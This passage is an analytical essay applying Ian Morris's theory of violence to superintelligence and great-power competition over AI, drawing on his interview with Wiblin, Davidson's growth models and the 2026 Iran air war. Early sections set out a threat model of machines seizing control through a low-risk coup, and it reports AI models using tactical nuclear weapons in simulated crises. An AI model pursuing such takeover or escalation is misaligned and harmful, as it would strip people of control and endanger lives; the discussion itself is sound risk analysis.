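Morris replied that people use violence when they expect to gain more than they lose. A professor who settled an argument by hitting a student with a rock would lose far more than he gained. Almost everyone in a modern state faces the same calculation, because the state is so much stronger than any citizen that attacking it is insane. Morris expects a superintelligence to be stronger still, with weapons that make human ones "look like peashooters". He thinks violence will dwindle away as the gap widens.

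He also questioned what machines would have to fight about. Europeans drove other people off land they wanted, but machines may not want land. They might compete with people for energy, but he thought a superintelligence would find new sources and regard human consumption as trivial. He said most human violence is about reputation and sexual competition rather than resources, and that the first two matter to people because they are evolved animals. He did not know whether machines would care about reputation, and Wiblin noted that they would not compete with people for mates.

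Wiblin's main argument was that machines might one day be in a position like that of a ruler in a country that lives off natural resources, such as Saudi Arabia or Russia. A ruler with an army can hold the oil fields there without keeping the population content or productive. Wiblin used chess to explain why machines might end up in that position. At first people beat computers, then for a few years a person and a computer together beat either alone, and finally the person only added mistakes. If the rest of the economy goes the same way, people will control a great deal of wealth while contributing almost nothing to it.

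He then described how a takeover might happen if machines did all the productive work and were far stronger than people. People would still want to decide what happens to the world, but the machines' preferences would differ slightly from theirs, and a coup would win the machines nearly everything at very little risk. Wiblin compared this to the founding of the United States, which is fairly peaceful now but was built by driving the previous inhabitants off almost all of their land. Better weapons made that possible, and he thought they could make a similar seizure possible again.

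Morris found it hard to imagine machines turning to violence unless they feared that people were about to destroy the equipment the machines depend on. He said four times in this exchange that he might be overoptimistic.

### What restrains the stronger side

A simple inequality separates the two positions, though neither man put it this way. Suppose one party can gain G by seizing what another holds. By attacking, it loses C in the fighting and V, the value of what the victims would have gone on producing for it. A purely self-interested party would attack when G is greater than C + V.

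Morris's comparison with the state concerns the weaker side. C is enormous for a citizen who attacks a government, so the citizen keeps the peace. But the same inequality of power brings C close to zero for a government that attacks a citizen, which leaves the government free to attack.

In Morris's theory of the ancient ruler, V protects the weaker side because the ruler can't tax dead subjects. In Wiblin's examples, V is small. An oil state can do without much of its population's labour, and settlers who wanted land often had little use for the people living on it. If machines do all the productive work, V falls to almost nothing for everybody.

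Morris's remaining argument is that G is small because machines will want little that people have. He may be right about land and status. But when C and V are both close to zero, even a small G is enough, and G need not come from wanting what people own. Later in the same interview, Wiblin observed that waste heat from a vast machine economy could make it hard to keep the Earth habitable for people. They could then lose the conditions they need to survive, even if no one attacked them.

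The comparison leaves out another restraint on modern states, which neither man raised. Their soldiers, officials and voters come from the population they rule, so a government that turns on its people needs many of them to help, while a machine enforcer might not need any human help.

Morris's own examples also support Wiblin. He discussed a paper by Matt Lowenstein, a colleague at Stanford, that likens relations between humans and AI to those between horses and humans. People domesticated horses in about 3000 BC, and the number of horses grew for thousands of years because they were useful. After engines replaced horses in the twentieth century, their number fell by more than 90 per cent without a war against them. Human numbers could likewise fall steeply while the rate of violent death, Morris's usual measure, stayed low. He later gave a gentler version, in which machines pursue aims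 that people cannot understand and mostly leave people alone, as he thinks humans do with most horses.

Morris makes a similar point with the extinct human species. *Homo sapiens* descended from earlier humans, and all the other kinds have disappeared. Archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans hunted them down or simply reproduced more successfully, and Morris says the hunting theory is now less popular. He doubts that the less intelligent species could have understood the threat, let alone organised a response. When Wiblin asked about the lessons of history for such contests, Morris called them "cold and hard" and said that, on past evidence, humanity in its present form would probably be extinct quite soon. He then questioned whether past evidence was the right guide to something so new.

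Wiblin suggested three ways to make peace more likely: give machines preferences similar to ours, make them averse to violence, and share the universe's abundant resources with them. Morris doubted that a built-in rule against harming people, like those in Asimov's robot stories, would hold, since a superintelligence could find a way around it. This objection is stronger against a rule than against a preference, because a machine that did not want to hurt people would have no reason to evade the rule. But Morris also thinks that machines will evolve under pressures that people only partly control, so even good preferences might not last. If neither rules nor preferences are reliable, his optimism rests on a guess about what machines will want, which he repeatedly says nobody can know.

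At the end of the 2023 interview, Morris said that the more he learned about AI, the less equipped he felt to write about it in detail. He suggested that a historian should work with people who really understand AI, "which I don't", so that they could correct the historian's mistakes. He had backed away from the subject partly because so many others were already doing interesting writing on it, and his book in progress dealt mainly with much earlier periods. The interview appears to be his most recent extended public statement on AI.

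## Testing the thesis against competition between states over AI, 2023 to 2026

Few people who write about rivalry over AI mention Morris, and his exchange with Wiblin remains the fullest attempt to apply his theory to the subject. Others draw on Rome, Britain and the Cold War for other purposes, but their arguments can still be used to test the thesis once it is clear what would make a conquest or a dominant power "productive" in the age of AI. Morris's mechanism implies four conditions for this, although he does not list them.

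The winner needs an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy, or the result is a deadlock like the one that divided Europe for centuries. The losers must have nowhere to go, and the winner must absorb them into its own society instead of driving them out or leaving them to fight among themselves. The winner must also gain from their peace and output, so that a self-interested ruler has a reason to protect them. The conclusions below are also inferences, made by applying Morris's theory to three ways that power over AI might be distributed.

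| Condition | One state far ahead | Two rival blocs | AI spread among small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Possible, if others cannot copy it | No | No |
| Losers cannot leave | Yes | Partly: smaller countries can change sides | Partly: groups can hide but need chips and power |
| Winner absorbs them | Doubtful | Partly, through dependence | No |
| Winner gains from their peace and output | Less as AI replaces labour | Less as AI replaces labour | Little |

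### One state far ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. The obvious way to get one is by force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a state could get one through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the larger one keeps the same proportional lead. Davidson thinks AI that can do all mental and physical work could break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend. He notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate significantly. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so output at time t is Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output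 at the start and k is a constant.

If one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the others have 40, the others grow only about threefold by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold. The leader then produces 98 per cent of the total. The equation soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before physical limits slow growth.

Countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as one economy, so the leader has to start this race with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73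 per cent. Britain produced only about a tenth of the world's output at its height, so the precedent is better evidence for fast relative growth than for reaching a majority. A coalition would have an easier task because the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

Davidson is least sure whether a leader could stop others from copying it. Spies and hackers steal designs, and buyers take products apart. Trade would spread the technology too. An American AI company might direct German workers in German factories to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. In reply to the copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems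 replaced the staff of AI companies, because no human would then know the secrets. This is a fair point about secrets inside a data centre, but it does not apply to robots that customers can dismantle.

Even a successful attempt would fit Morris's theory badly. When Rome absorbed a province, it gained taxpayers and soldiers, which added to its lead. Davidson's leading country stays ahead by refusing to sell other countries the things that would make them rich, and it doesn't absorb them. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing energy and materials in space. It might then need other countries even less. If it wanted to absorb them, it would have to annex them and then maintain forces that could hold them.

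### The air war against Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, offers some evidence of what a large military lead can achieve. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

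The defence analyst John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026) that strategic bombing has failed again, even with AI. He writes that few bombing campaigns have won a war by themselves, and that the campaign against Iran did not make Tehran submit. He calculates that about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each, too little time for a person to check the AI's work. His calculation assumes that officers review targets one at a time, but many teams can work at once.

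Arquilla also blames AI's use of old data for a strike on a school that killed 150 people on the first day. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a New York Times report that a US military inquiry instead found human error, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated coordinates. In both accounts, the strike resulted from old information, which faster planning does not correct.

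Others judged the campaign a success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Epic Challenge* credits it with destroying 90 per cent of Iran's ability to strike back within the first week. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) goes further and says that Iran could no longer make long-range drones. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) is more cautious. American commanders reported sinking 90 per cent of the regular fleet, but half of the Revolutionary Guards' small attack boats survived. By one intelligence estimate, up to half of the drones also survived.

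The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco accept that the United States won control of the upper air. They think it lost a second contest close to the ground, where cheap drones and missiles made the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for shipping. The threat of attack pushed American forces back to bases from which they could bomb Iran but could not police a strait 21 miles wide. By July, Bremer and Grieco thought the emerging deal was a draw at best.

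AI did not remove the other limits on American power either. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, working from a target list they had kept for years. The pace then eased, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests commanders were saving scarce missiles that cost around $3.5 million each.

This was an air campaign with limited aims, fought with the AI of early 2026, so it cannot rule out the much larger lead that Davidson imagines. It still suggests that a state able to destroy a country from the air may be unable to govern it. Morris's Leviathan has to reach people where they live and punish them if they fight, which bombers cannot do from a distance.

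### Two rival blocs

If the United States and China stay roughly level, neither can absorb the other, and peace between them has to come from fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to maintain that fear, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state about to build an AI that would let it dominate the world, or that it might fail to control, would threaten every rival's survival. Its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to build such an AI. The paper recommends that states spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a data centre is less likely to start a wider war.

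Sabotage is difficult to time because it has to happen before the rival succeeds, whereas a country can see nuclear missiles coming and still retaliate after they land. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected in 2025 that states could not reliably tell how close a rival was to succeeding, or be sure that an attack would do more than delay it. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm. A government that feared missing the moment might strike too early, and one that expected an early strike might hide its work. Rivals in AI may understand each other much less well than the two Cold War powers did.

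Deterrence also needs decision-makers who fear escalation. Arquilla cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran 21 simulated crises with three AI models. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. The models might advise differently in a real crisis, where people could die, but governments would be unwise to rely on that.

Schmidt returned to the subject in October 2026, in a Foreign Affairs essay with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford (Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, 2026). They argue that the United States and China are becoming empires of a new kind. For decades anyone could copy software at almost no cost, but advanced AI depends on scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, which a few companies in the two countries control. Everyone else has to use models they cannot inspect, through services that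 the supplier can reprice or withdraw overnight. They compare this to nineteenth-century Britain, whose power came less from territory than from coaling stations, straits, telegraph cables and the pound.

They expect such empires to fail through exhaustion more often than defeat. In their view, a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, strategic commitments around the world, and generous welfare at home. All three are paid for from the same budget, and in 2024 the United States already spent more on interest, about $881 billion, than on defence. They use the battleship *Dreadnought* as an example of how a technological advance can weaken the leader's own position. When Britain launched it in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete from a nearly equal start. British naval spending doubled between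 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions.

That example partly contradicts the trade-off. Before 1914 the British government raised taxes, paid for both battleships and pensions, and kept its naval lead. It faced the harder choice only after two world wars, when its debt was about two and a half times national income. Andrew Watt, commenting on the essay, objects that a government's debts in its own currency are not a crushing burden, and that the essay confuses them with limits on real resources. The trade-off still holds after this correction, because electricity that runs a data centre cannot also heat homes. But if AI brought anything like the growth in Davidson's model, a state that got through the expensive early years might afford all three.

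The existence of two suppliers matters more to Morris's thesis than the cost. A country that depends on American AI can threaten to turn to China, a protection that Rome's neighbours lacked. Having two suppliers also means that neither power can fully pacify the countries between them, and the two powers may arm opposite sides in other people's wars. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt see a particular danger in Taiwan, whose advanced chips neither side can replace. They favour agreed limits on models that could mount cyberattacks or design biological agents, though they expect monitoring to be hard. In June, Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) had found little sign of any AI arms control agreement.

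### Small groups and the steppe

AI could also spread so widely that small groups can do serious harm. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls AI's potential effects on nonproliferation and counterterrorism increasingly worrisome. Morris's nearest precedent is the steppe cavalry, who raided rich empires and rode out of reach. Iran is a state, but it refined its drone tactics through Houthi attacks in the Red Sea and militia operations in Iraq. One American long-range missile costs as much as 175 drones at $20,000 each.

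As on the steppe, a government may win every battle and still find nobody to absorb, because the survivors scatter and can raid again at little expense. Unlike herders, who bred their own horses on their own grass, a small group with a capable AI needs chips, electricity and usually a model that somebody else trained. *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) quotes the latest Global Peace Index, a yearly ranking of countries, on how AI is "lowering the marginal cost of lethality" while concentrating computing power in a few firms and states. A government that controls chips therefore has leverage over small groups that no emperor had over the nomads, though this leverage is incomplete because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

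The index counts 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since the Second World War, and more than 181,000 people killed in conflicts in 2025, or about one person in 45,000. Morris put violent deaths in 2012 at one person in 4,375. The two counts may not cover the same deaths, but the comparison shows that the rate of violent death can be low even when there are so many conflicts.

### Companies that governments depend on

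Governments now depend on private companies for advanced AI, much as late Roman and Han rulers came to rely on noblemen for troops. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the use of its Claude models for any lawful military purpose, and the company refused to remove its safeguards. On 27 February, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that no American company had received before, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute. Most agencies got six months to stop using the technology, which suggests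 that they could not easily do without it.

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company that began with $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He first estimated that doubling would take about a year, but later came to see a faster pace as more plausible. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening, and the Anthropic dispute shows how quickly a government can act against a company that defies it.

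### Rulers who do not need workers

Automation weakens a self-interested ruler's reason to keep subjects alive and prosperous, whoever leads in AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes an argument similar to Wiblin's oil-state comparison. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their people. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put many governments and companies in this position at once. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, educating people and keeping them healthy would no longer pay for itself.

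*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to a state's need for human workers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines did these jobs, elections and laws might survive, but people would have less power to enforce them. No ruler would have to plan this. States would be under pressure to replace people, because any state that kept them in jobs machines did better would fall behind its rivals. By contrast, the ancient arms races Morris describes made rulers need more people.

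People may remain useful for longer than this suggests. Davidson expects AI's mental work to depend heavily on human physical labor and existing factories at first, which would make both more valuable. That would delay people's loss of usefulness, but in his model of rapid growth he assumes that machines eventually do the physical work too.

A stronger reply is that democracies already support people who produce little. They spend heavily on pensioners, who vote and whose children expect the same treatment in old age. Norway, which had a working democracy before it found oil, has used the revenue to support its population. If output rose a hundredfold, a government could also maintain everyone's present standard of living with about one per cent of it. These are good reasons to doubt that automation must lead to neglect, provided that voters can still remove a government whose police and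 army no longer depend on them.

A conquered people would have much less protection, since they do not vote in the winner's elections. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt write that the AI powers already rely on poorer countries for minerals, from places such as Congo and Indonesia, and for workers in Kenya and the Philippines who label training data for a few dollars an hour. If machines take over the labelling, the AI powers will still want the minerals, but a foreign power can guard a mine without keeping the people around it safe.
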